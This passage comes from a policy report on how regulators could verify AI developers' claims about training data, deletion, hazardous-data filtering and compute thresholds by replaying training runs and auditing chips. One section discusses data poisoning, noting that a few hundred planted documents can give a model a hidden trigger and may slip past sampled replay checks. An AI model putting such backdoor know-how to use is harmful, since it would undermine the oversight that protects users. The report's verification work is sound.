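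How much the objection matters depends on what the law requires. If a law prescribed a particular kind of safety training and accepted a successful replay as compliance, developers would have a strong reason to do the minimum. They have less reason to do the minimum under a law that only requires them to describe their safety training truthfully, because a successful replay then just confirms their description. The regulator should still publish the behavioural results next to that confirmation, so that customers don't mistake an accurate account of the training for evidence that it worked.

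## Checking that data was left out

A developer can support a claim that it trained on a particular document by pointing to the segment that used it. The regulator then compares the document with the committed hashes and replays only that segment. A claim that the document was left out is harder to support, because the developer has to account for every segment and for everything that shaped the weights before the first segment.

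Tests of the finished model can't reliably show that a text was left out of training. A common method compares how well the model predicts the suspect text with how well it predicts similar text it wasn't trained on. If the model does much better on the suspect text, the developer probably used it. If it does no better, the developer may still have used it, because training on a document can have an effect too small to detect. A model can also appear to have been trained on a text when it wasn't. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites experiments in which language models reproduced, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

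*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a dataset was left out of training. It compares the model's token probabilities with those of a reference model that did not train on the dataset. In the paper's experiments, the test reliably recognized unused datasets. A regulator could use it as an inexpensive first check, but it works on whole datasets, not single documents, and someone has to be sure that the reference model never trained on the dataset.

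### The three parts of an exclusion claim

Suppose a developer says that it left the medical records in a certain database out of the training data. The claim is true only if all of the following are true:

- The declared dataset does not contain the records.
- The developer did not train on anything it left undeclared.
- The starting weights did not come from a model that had learned from the records.

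The regulator checks the declared dataset by searching the files that match the committed hashes. This requires all the files but no training. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a tree, so that a developer can reveal some training examples and keep the rest private. This can prove that a document is in the dataset, but proving that it is missing requires a search of the whole dataset. Liu and Sharma's signed step records have a similar limit. They include a second, faster hash that lets a verifier look up any fragment of text, but the scheme protects against false claims of exclusion only if the verifier also has access to the training data.

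Replay is the check for undeclared data, because extra training moves the weights away from where the declared data would take them.

The starting weights need the provenance check described earlier. If the developer built on an existing model, the regulator also has to search that model's training data, and the data of any model before it. If a company fine-tunes an open model whose developer never released its training data, nobody can check the company's claim that data was left out, however good the company's own records are.

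### A large corpus and a single book

What replay can find depends heavily on the size of the excluded material. The run in the earlier example uses 10^25 FLOP, is divided into 10,000 segments, and produces a model with 300 billion weights. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, it trains on about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 560 million per segment.

Suppose an undeclared corpus makes up 5% of the training data and the developer mixed it in evenly. The developer's record of every segment is then false, so a single replay should expose the corpus. Choi and colleagues detected additions in this size range by replay. If the developer instead confined the corpus to 5% of the segments, a 95% chance of catching it would require 59 random replays, according to the detection formula.

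A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, which fits easily into one training step. Only one segment is false, so 59 random replays have a 0.59% chance of including it. Even if the regulator drew the right segment, the book would make up only about 0.02% of its tokens. The smallest addition in the main replay experiments by Choi and colleagues was 5%, about two hundred times as large. A comparison with a tolerance could therefore easily miss the book.

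Poisoned documents, planted to give a model a hidden trigger, may number only a few hundred. If 300 of them are scattered at random, they fall into about 296 different segments, and 59 replays have an 83% chance of drawing at least one of those segments. But nearly all of them contain just one poisoned document among hundreds of millions of tokens, so the regulator would notice only if it required the replay to match the original bit for bit. If all 300 documents are in one segment, the chance of drawing it is 0.59% again.

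Choi and colleagues therefore state that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. Donaghy and colleagues also object that sampled checks can miss a backdoor, because a developer can create one with only a few documents. They propose replaying every step exactly, with the work divided among many volunteers. This is realistic for Open-1B. At about 15 minutes per step on one H100 chip, its 80,957 steps would take roughly 20,000 chip-hours and cost about $50,000. A full replay of the 10^25 FLOP run would cost at least as much as the original training, or $17 million. A regulator might spend that in one very serious case, but not routinely.

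A regulator may be able to look for a book more cheaply. The memorization test misses added data when the verifier doesn't know what to test, but in an exclusion claim the regulator knows which material is supposed to be absent. It could split the book into 100 passages, measure the model's loss on them at every checkpoint, and look for a training segment after which memorization of most passages rises unusually. Running the book's 130,000 tokens through 10,000 checkpoints would take about 540 chip-hours, or $1,400, plus the time to load the files. If the regulator flagged every segment in which memorization rose by more than the median amount for at least 70 of the 100 passages, chance would produce fewer than one false alarm in the whole run. The regulator could then replay each flagged segment for about $1,700.

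This calculation wrongly treats the passages as independent. Training on another book in the same genre might raise the results for all of them at once and cause more false alarms. The published experiments also used much smaller models and did not look for single books. The idea is still worth testing, because random sampling has almost no chance of finding one book.

### A matching record may fit more than one dataset

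A record could also name the wrong data and still pass, which is a harder problem than leaving data out. Training data affects the weights only through the average gradient of each batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. A regulator that accepts small differences will therefore accept any batch whose average is close enough. The record then shows only that the declared data could have produced the weights, not that it did. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a complete log of training cannot formally prove that a data point was left out.

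How much this matters in practice depends on the tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested the known kinds of substituted record on models with up to 5.7 million weights. When a record misstated a whole batch, the error on replay was at least 100 times the hardware noise, and at least 10,000 times in the more precise number formats. A regulator that set its tolerance no higher than the measured noise would have rejected all of these records.

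Records that misstated a single example in a large batch were harder to reject. Their error varied widely during training and was sometimes no larger than the noise. This case matters most when checking whether one book or one person's file was left out. Low-precision training made the noise up to 1,000 times larger, which is a concern because the industry is moving toward lower precision. The tolerance is also hard to set without the developer's model of chip. In one test, honest replays on a different chip differed by up to 100 times as much as replays on the same one, so a regulator that calibrated on its own hardware would have failed an honest developer.

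Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They ask how much of the space of possible data could stand in for a given example, if the gradient has to match within a tolerance ε. Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of that set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe one example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance shrinks the bound by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Ordinary data will therefore almost never match by accident, and Dixit and colleagues expect that data built to match would look odd enough for statistical tests to notice. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The analysis treats data as points in a continuous space, whereas text consists of separate words, and a dishonest developer would search for a match instead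 of waiting for one.

Requiring the re-run to match exactly removes the leeway that a tolerance gives a developer to substitute other data. In theory, two different batches can still give exactly the same gradient, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a matching batch of valid data is computationally infeasible even for simple models. Advance commitment and the data-dependent seed also stop a developer from fitting a substitute dataset to weights it already has. Together, these measures don't prove that data was left out, but they are probably enough for a regulator that can also impose penalties.

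Even an exact replay cannot show which of two sources a text came from if the copies are identical. A developer might have bought a book from its publisher or taken it from a pirated collection, and training would be the same either way. A regulator can use replay to confirm that the model was trained on the book, but needs receipts and download records to find out where the copy came from.

### Deleting data and deleting models

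The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If a model has already trained on the data, retraining without it is the most reliable way to remove its influence. Retraining is expensive, so a developer has a motive to keep the old model and present an edited log. Thudi and colleagues argue that comparing weights can't establish whether a record was deleted, because training with or without it might produce the same weights. In their view, the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it carried out a particular deletion procedure, designed so that outsiders can check it.

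Retraining with a seed that depends on the data is one such procedure, because removing even one record changes the starting weights. If a developer deletes a record from the log but submits the old checkpoints, the first checkpoint will not match the starting weights for the edited log, and the developer will fail the check before the regulator replays any training.

Many developers would rather adjust the existing weights to reduce the record's influence, which takes far less computing than retraining. A regulator could replay the adjustment to confirm that the developer carried it out, but this would not show that the influence is gone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that such methods do not guarantee what the model will produce afterwards. A law that accepts these methods should name the procedure, not just require that the model "forget" the record.

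Authorities can also order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission.

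A company that says it has deleted a model is likely to claim next that the replacement was made without using the old one. Replay can help check that second claim, though it can't show that the company kept no copy of the deleted model. If the replacement started from random weights and its chain of hashes is complete, the old weights did not go into it. The regulator would still have to search the new training data for the unlawfully obtained material and for text that the old model generated.

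### Leaving out biological-hazard data

Some developers leave data out for safety. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded a large set of viral proteins. In both cases, the public has to trust that the developers excluded the data as described.

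In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and others on data without documents related to dangerous biology. They used another language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 specialist documents. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The milder filter ran some of the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

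The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the hazardous topics and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing post-training methods lasted. This resistance matters for models with public weights, which anyone can train further.

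A regulator can readily check a claim to have used such a filter. If the developer had trained on the unfiltered data, the difference would affect nearly every segment, so a few replays would expose the false claim. The regulator can also repeat the filtering. For the stricter version, it can search the committed dataset for the listed terms on ordinary processors and should find no document containing two of them. The full filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $7,200 at the price used earlier.

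### What a clean replay leaves open

Re-running the filter reproduces any mistakes it made the first time. For example, a document that describes a dangerous technique in unusual words will get past the list of terms both times. The regulator can therefore confirm that the developer applied the filter, but not that no hazardous material remained. To check the broader claim, the regulator would have to read a random sample of what the filter let through and estimate how much hazardous material it missed.

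Copyright has a similar problem with wording. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes a US court ruling that allowed authors to inspect OpenAI's training data for their work. An inspector would probably search for exact strings of words, but the authors would also care about paraphrases, translations and copies full of typing errors. Comparing hashes is even stricter, since changing one comma produces a different hash. Models can also piece together a text from fragments, even when no long string of it appears in the training data. The paper therefore calls for definitions of "included in the training data" that don't depend on exact overlap. Until regulators have such a definition, a search that finds nothing only shows that the dataset contains no close copies.

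As with distillation, excluded material can enter the training data through text written by another model that learned from it. A regulator could require developers to label machine-written documents and name the model that wrote each one, but replay can't confirm that the labels are correct.

Leaving the data out may achieve less than the developer hopes. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes its developers had excluded, which improved some of the capabilities the exclusion was meant to limit. A claim that data was left out applies only to one set of weights, and no longer holds once someone trains those weights further.

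### Laws that create exclusion claims

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must state, among other things, whether the data includes personal information and whether any of it is protected by copyright, trademark or patent. A developer that answers "no" to either question is claiming that its training data excludes that kind of material.

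Few large developers seem likely to do so. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* quotes Google's summary, in which the company states that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. In its summary, OpenAI lists broad kinds of sources and says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information. Anthropic's is more detailed, but the paper finds none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright. Even with a complete training transcript, a regulator could check little in statements like these, because they rule out almost nothing. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech.

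The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. Providers also need a policy for complying with copyright law, and they may have to confirm that they filtered their data to follow it. That confirmation could be more useful than the summary, because a regulator can re-run the filter.

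The same paper argues that disclosure rules of this kind fail unless someone checks the disclosures. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The state's Attorney General can probably act under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Fines for breaking the AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A full and honest summary may also lead to a copyright suit that costs the developer far more than the penalty for a vague summary.

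The paper's main evidence is the history of food labels in the United States. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up on verifying labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

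The comparison supports the paper's argument, but it also suggests that replay alone would not solve the problem. Food inspectors had laboratory tests for vitamins but could not test enough of the hundreds of thousands of claims on the market. The number of companies that train large models is much smaller, so a regulator could audit a fair share of them. It would still need a budget, technical staff and a law that makes developers commit to something specific.

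### A proposal to approve the data instead

Proving that all training data came from an approved collection may be easier than proving that each forbidden item was left out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust, a public body that would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Developers who joined would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the proposal includes three checks to enforce that promise.

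To confirm that a developer used the trust's data, the trust would hide secret pairs of inputs and responses in its collection and test whether the finished model had learned them. This wouldn't reveal whether the developer had also trained on other data. To check that, Chan and colleagues would use the proof-of-learning method of Jia and colleagues. The developer would hand over its checkpoints, and the trust would run a statistical test of whether the starting weights were random, then re-run selected segments of training. To confirm that the developer had released the same model, the trust would give a hash of the final weights to the cloud provider, which would refuse to run any other model.

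Such a trust would make the declared data much easier to search, because it could search its collection once for medical records or hazardous biology, and the result would hold for every developer that used the collection unchanged. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the check for undeclared data is the weak point. They mention choosing the segments where the weights moved the most, but no known way of choosing segments has a formal guarantee, and a few added documents would hardly move the weights. The statistical test of the starting weights is also weaker than using a seed that depends on the data. Choi and colleagues proposed this kind of seed later that year because statistical tests of the starting weights leave a developer too much freedom.

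Chan and colleagues also raise practical problems. Developers may not want to hand over their weights, and the trust would have to pay for replaying the runs of many companies. If a company serves the model from its own hardware, no cloud provider can compare the hashes. Small teams could collect data from the internet without dealing with the trust. Text written by models may also replace human writing as training data, which would weaken the trust's bargaining position and make it harder to tell what a model had really learned from.

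## Checking that training stayed under a compute threshold

Several laws place extra duties on developers that train a model using more than a certain number of operations. A developer below the threshold usually has nothing to report, so the regulator may learn of its claim to be exempt only by asking. To check the claim, the regulator has to find out how much compute the declared run used and whether the developer did any other training that should have counted.

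### Where the lines are

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

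California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes later training. Including integer operations matters because some developers train partly in whole numbers, as Gensyn did for Open-1B, while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law also covers a developer that has only begun to train a model above the threshold. New York uses the same threshold in its RAISE Act, which it amended to follow California's law closely.

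These thresholds may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In California, the Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on redefining which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

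### Six operations per weight and token

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, explain the rule of six operations used earlier. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per weight. Working backward through the network to find the gradient takes about four. With N weights and D tokens, the total is therefore

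C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes in just under the EU's systemic-risk line:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

With 20 trillion tokens, the same model is over the line, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It crosses at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

N counts only the weights active for each token. The formula leaves out some of the computation for long texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed one.

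The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The true total could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP when a developer honestly estimates 9 × 10^24, and any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a total above the 10^25 threshold. The developer must make its estimate before the main run. If the estimate passes 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in development or use. In the example, the developer has 10^24 FLOP left for everything after the main run, a ninth of what the main run used. A large programme of reinforcement learning could easily use that up.

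### What the total includes

For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only computing that directly changes the weights, while for the 10^25 threshold it counts nearly all computing that makes the model more capable. The table compares these rules with what a regulator would learn by replaying the training run.

| Computing | Counts toward the EU's 10^25? | Does replaying the run measure it? |
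|---|---|---|
| Training steps, including post-training | Yes | Yes |
| Generating training text that stays private, including text the developer discards | Yes | No |
| Generating training text that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Earlier training of weights that the model takes over | Yes | Only if the regulator also replays the earlier run |
| Training a separate teacher model or grader | No | No |
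| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | Yes |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No | No |

Text generated by models is the largest gap. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count toward the threshold. If the model that writes the samples is as large as the one in training, and the samples are equally long, generating a sample takes 2 units of compute and training on one takes 6. Generation then takes 200 units and training takes 60, so a regulator that measured only the training steps would find less than a quarter of the total. The discarded samples never enter a training step, so the regulator needs the logs of the generation job to count them.

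It can also be unclear how much compute to count when a model reuses weights from earlier models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Adding up their training compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest gives 10^25. They prefer the second method because it is more practical, although they recognize that it could let a developer hide compute. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined weights. They don't explain how much to count when a model reuses only a small share of another model's weights. Solar Open 2, for example, took 2.3% of its own weights from another model. In either case, the regulator has to check where the starting weights came from before it can verify the total.

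The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes the provider responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 6.7 trillion more tokens. A company that can't find out or estimate the original training compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

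### Measuring a declared run

A regulator with the training transcript can measure the formula's two inputs instead of accepting the developer's figures. It can count the weights in any checkpoint and the tokens in each batch during a replay. During the replay it can also run a profiler, a program that counts the operations a model performs as it runs.

Suppose each step in the 15-trillion-token run uses 10 million tokens. One step then takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the record should list 1.5 million steps. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints, each segment has 150 steps and takes 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Replaying one segment is enough to check the compute per step if the batch size and the model stay the same throughout the run.

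The number of steps is easier to understate. If the developer actually trained on 20 trillion tokens but left a quarter of the steps out of the record, spread evenly over the run, each segment contained 200 steps but the record lists only 150. When the regulator replays a segment for 150 steps, the weights move only part of the way to the recorded closing checkpoint. Because the record of every segment is false, one replay should be enough to expose it.

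A developer might instead have left steps out of the record in only a few segments. Even then, the developer in the example would need about 167,000 undeclared steps to get from 9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, as many as the record lists for 1,100 whole segments. If 100 segments contained them all, each would include about twelve times as much training as the record shows. The weights would normally move much further in those segments than in neighbouring ones, and the regulator could see that by comparing checkpoints, without replaying any training. This makes undeclared steps within a run far easier to find than a single undeclared book. The regulator probably doesn't need bit-for-bit reproducibility here, since differences of this size should stand out from hardware noise.

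### Recomputation

The chips can perform many more operations than the law counts. When a model processes a batch, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which the software needs again to compute the gradient. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard most of them and recalculate each layer's activations when the gradient calculation reaches that layer.

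Recalculating all of the activations requires one more forward pass. The work per weight and token rises from 2 + 4 = 6 operations to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so in a run declared at 10^25 FLOP the chips perform about 1.33 × 10^25. If a memory shortage forces the software to calculate half of the activations a third time, the work rises to 9 operations and the total to 1.5 × 10^25. The developer hasn't made a false declaration in either case, because the Commission's guidelines exclude recomputation from the count.

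The counting rule can decide whether a model is over the threshold. With full recomputation, the chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in the example's 15-trillion-token run, the same number as in the 20-trillion-token run without recomputation. The two runs would look much the same on an operation counter or an electricity meter, but only the longer one is over the EU's threshold. The regulator can tell them apart with a replay, because the transcript includes the setting that turns recomputation on. The regulator can also count the tokens directly.

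Leaving recomputation out is sensible because recomputation adds nothing to what the model learns. If the law counted it, two developers could train identical models and only one might exceed the threshold, because its chips had less memory. California's definition refers to the computing power used in training and doesn't mention recomputation. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula would reach about 1.07 × 10^26 with full recomputation, so a developer and the state could both count carefully and still disagree about whether SB 53 applies.

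### Runs that nobody declared

Replay can confirm the size of a training run if the regulator has its transcript, but it can't show that no other run exists. A developer might accurately declare a small model and not declare a larger one. To look for undeclared training, the regulator has to start from the chips rather than from transcripts.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. They wrote mainly about treaties but expect many of their methods to work for domestic rules too. For a national regulator, the procedure could go like this:

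1. The developer lists all the AI chips it owned or rented during the period.
2. The regulator multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period to find the total available chip-hours.
3. The developer keeps a register of what the chips did, with the hours for each training run, experiment and customer service.
4. The regulator checks a sample of the entries. For training, it replays segments and compares the time they take with the hours in the register.
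5. It subtracts the verified hours from the total and calculates whether the remainder would be enough for a run over the legal line.

The timing in step 4 matters because a developer could overstate the hours of a real job to hide another job. If a segment takes 600 chip-hours to replay on the same type of chip and the register lists 900, the developer has to explain the difference. Chip-hours listed as serving customers need other evidence, such as the number of tokens the developer billed.

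How much the developer has to account for depends on how many chips it has. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million.

| Chips used for a year | Available chip-hours | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 44 million | 16% | More than all of them |
| 20,000 | 175 million | 4% | 40% |
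| 100,000 | 876 million | 0.8% | 8% |

A developer with 5,000 chips can rule out an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP by accounting for a little over 84% of its chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, it has to account for more than 99%, which seems infeasible for a company that runs thousands of experiments and serves millions of users. Compute accounting therefore suits developers that have few chips relative to the threshold. This limitation matters less under the EU's threshold, because a company with 100,000 AI chips will usually have already declared at least one model above it, and the developers most likely to claim that they are below it have fewer chips.

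Scher and Thiergart themselves call the argument from the remaining hours "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying what chips do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against a developer that tries to disguise its training. If a classifier mislabelled 5% of the chip-hours of a developer with 100,000 chips, the mislabelled hours would be enough for six training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

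### Cloud providers' records

The records that a regulator could use most easily already exist. Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which log the type and number of chips, the hours and the network connections in order to send bills. The Commission's formula for estimating compute from hardware works with such records:

C = N × H × U × L

In this formula N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip, L is the time in seconds and U is utilization, the share of the peak speed that the chips achieved. Suppose a bill shows 10,000 chips for 26 days (2.25 million seconds). With a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of NVIDIA's H100 chip in 16-bit training, and a utilization of 40%, the total is

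10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.25 × 10^6 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

With the same chips, the 20-trillion-token run would take about 35 days. The chip count and the dates come from a company with its own reasons to keep accurate bills, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its model or data. For reasons like these, Erben and colleagues recommend hardware-based measurement as the main method for regulators.

The weak point is utilization, which the bill doesn't show. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for language models, so the same bill is consistent with anything from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilization can also be measured in two ways. Model utilization is calculated from the number of tokens processed per second and excludes recomputation, while a counter on the chip includes it. With full recomputation, the same training could have a utilization of 40% when calculated from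 tokens and 53% by the counter. The Commission's formula doesn't specify which to use, but it excludes recomputation, which implies the token-based measure.

A regulator can ask the developer for both the hardware estimate and the 6ND estimate, and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a violation, but note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The regulator also can't detect fraud this way if the developer supplies all the numbers. The regulator could estimate compute a third way, from the electricity used, since the AI Act already requires developers to document energy consumption.

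Billing records have gaps too. They don't cover chips that the developer owns, and each provider sees only its own customers, so a run split between two providers may look like two small ones. Some cloud companies also develop AI, which makes their records less independent. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often depend on foreign companies or governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request the records from their cloud providers and submit them as evidence.

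In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers. They designed these audits for US export controls and rate their likely effectiveness as medium. Nobody uses the audits for export checks yet, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that the government could introduce them within about a year.

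### Inspecting chips instead of accounts

Shavit's 2023 proposal avoids the need to explain nearly every chip-hour. Built-in software on each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspector would read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for each one. Even one unexplained hash would be evidence of an undeclared run.

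The number of chips to inspect follows from the same reasoning as the number of segments to replay. For a run that lasts a year, the chance that one random inspection finds a relevant hash is

q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the developer has. The first bracket is the share of the chips the run occupies. The second is the chance that a chip has saved at least one hash since the last round of inspections, where f is the average number of hashes per day and m is the number of days between rounds. To catch the run with probability p, the inspector needs ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) inspections over the year.

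One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP by a developer with 100,000 chips. An H100 working at full speed does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the developer's chips. With monthly inspections, 95% of those 314 chips have saved a hash, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3% chance of holding a hash from the run. A 90% chance of detecting the run therefore requires checking 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would be less than a full-time job for one person. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, a little above California's threshold, checking 60 chips would be enough.

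The calculation only covers runs of at least twice the stated size, H. A hash saved before a run reaches H doesn't show that the run exceeded H, since the developer could have stopped there, and soon after a run passes H, its chips have had little time to save a hash that does. To have a 90% chance of catching a run by the time it reaches 10^25 FLOP, the inspector has to set H at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,530.

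This is modest work compared with accounting for 99% of a large developer's chip-hours. But the method needs logging software that today's chips don't have, and many older chips lack the security features to support it. Shavit also expects that some chips would need exemptions, because the software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate models. A related idea is to put meters on chips to count operations. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. A regulator that has to enforce a threshold now can't rely on either method.

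### Does replay add enough to be worth using?

Regulators currently rely on what developers report. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported training compute or to confirm that developers had disclosed all their runs. For the UK, the study looked at developers' voluntary cooperation, and for the United States, at an executive order revoked in 2025. It didn't assess the state laws in California and New York. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission's powers to evaluate models and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand figures, but it still needs a method for testing them.

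In many cases, a regulator can answer the question from billing records without a replay. If a developer used H100 chips in 16-bit training for less than 4.6 million chip-hours, it couldn't have reached 10^25 FLOP even at 60% utilization. If it used them for more than 13.9 million chip-hours on one model, it would have passed the threshold even at 20% utilization, unless recomputation or failed runs took up a large part of the time. The regulator should halve both limits for training in 8-bit formats, which is about twice as fast.

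Replay is useful between those limits. The example run falls in this range, both at 6.25 million chip-hours and at 8.3 million with full recomputation. Replaying one segment would cost about $1,600 at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier. It would show the regulator the work per step, the real utilization, and whether the chips were recalculating activations. Replaying 59 segments, to check for missing steps as well, would cost about $92,000. Storage is again the larger expense. At 10 bytes per weight, 10,000 checkpoints would take 10 petabytes and cost $200,000 a month. Because an understated run would have to omit so many steps, 1,000 checkpoints should be enough, and storing them would cost $20,000 a month.

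The strongest objection to replay is that it reveals the model's design and training data, which developers guard more closely than their cloud bills, but corrects the compute estimate by a factor of two at most. Legal thresholds are only rough indicators of risk, and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9 × 10^24. Such a small correction would be a weak reason to make every developer keep a full training transcript. But if a developer already has to keep one so that the regulator can check the model's origin or its safety training, using it to measure compute takes very little extra work. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to spend most of it on finding out which chips each developer uses and what for, since a large undeclared run is a more serious violation than a slightly low estimate.

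## What the law lets a regulator demand, and where regulators already repeat firms' calculations

A regulator that wants to replay part of a training run needs five things from the law:

1. a duty on the developer to record the training transcript and keep it;
2. access to the data, the code and the checkpoints;
3. a secure place to run them, with enough chips;
4. protection for the developer's trade secrets;
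5. a penalty for refusing access or supplying false records.

A legislature could add most of these after a dispute has begun, but it could not restore a missing record of the training run. If a developer has deleted its checkpoints or never fixed the order of its data, a regulator cannot obtain them, whatever its powers of access. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require developers to keep a training transcript.

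### How far access reaches under the EU's AI Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. *Article 91* of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to write and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the Office's other powers as dependent on this one, because the Office can't judge compliance without knowing how developers trained their models.

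The documentation required by Annex XI of the Act only describes training. It includes the main design choices, the type and origin of the data, and the computing used. A developer can supply all of that without keeping any intermediate checkpoints. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years, but those versions also only describe training.

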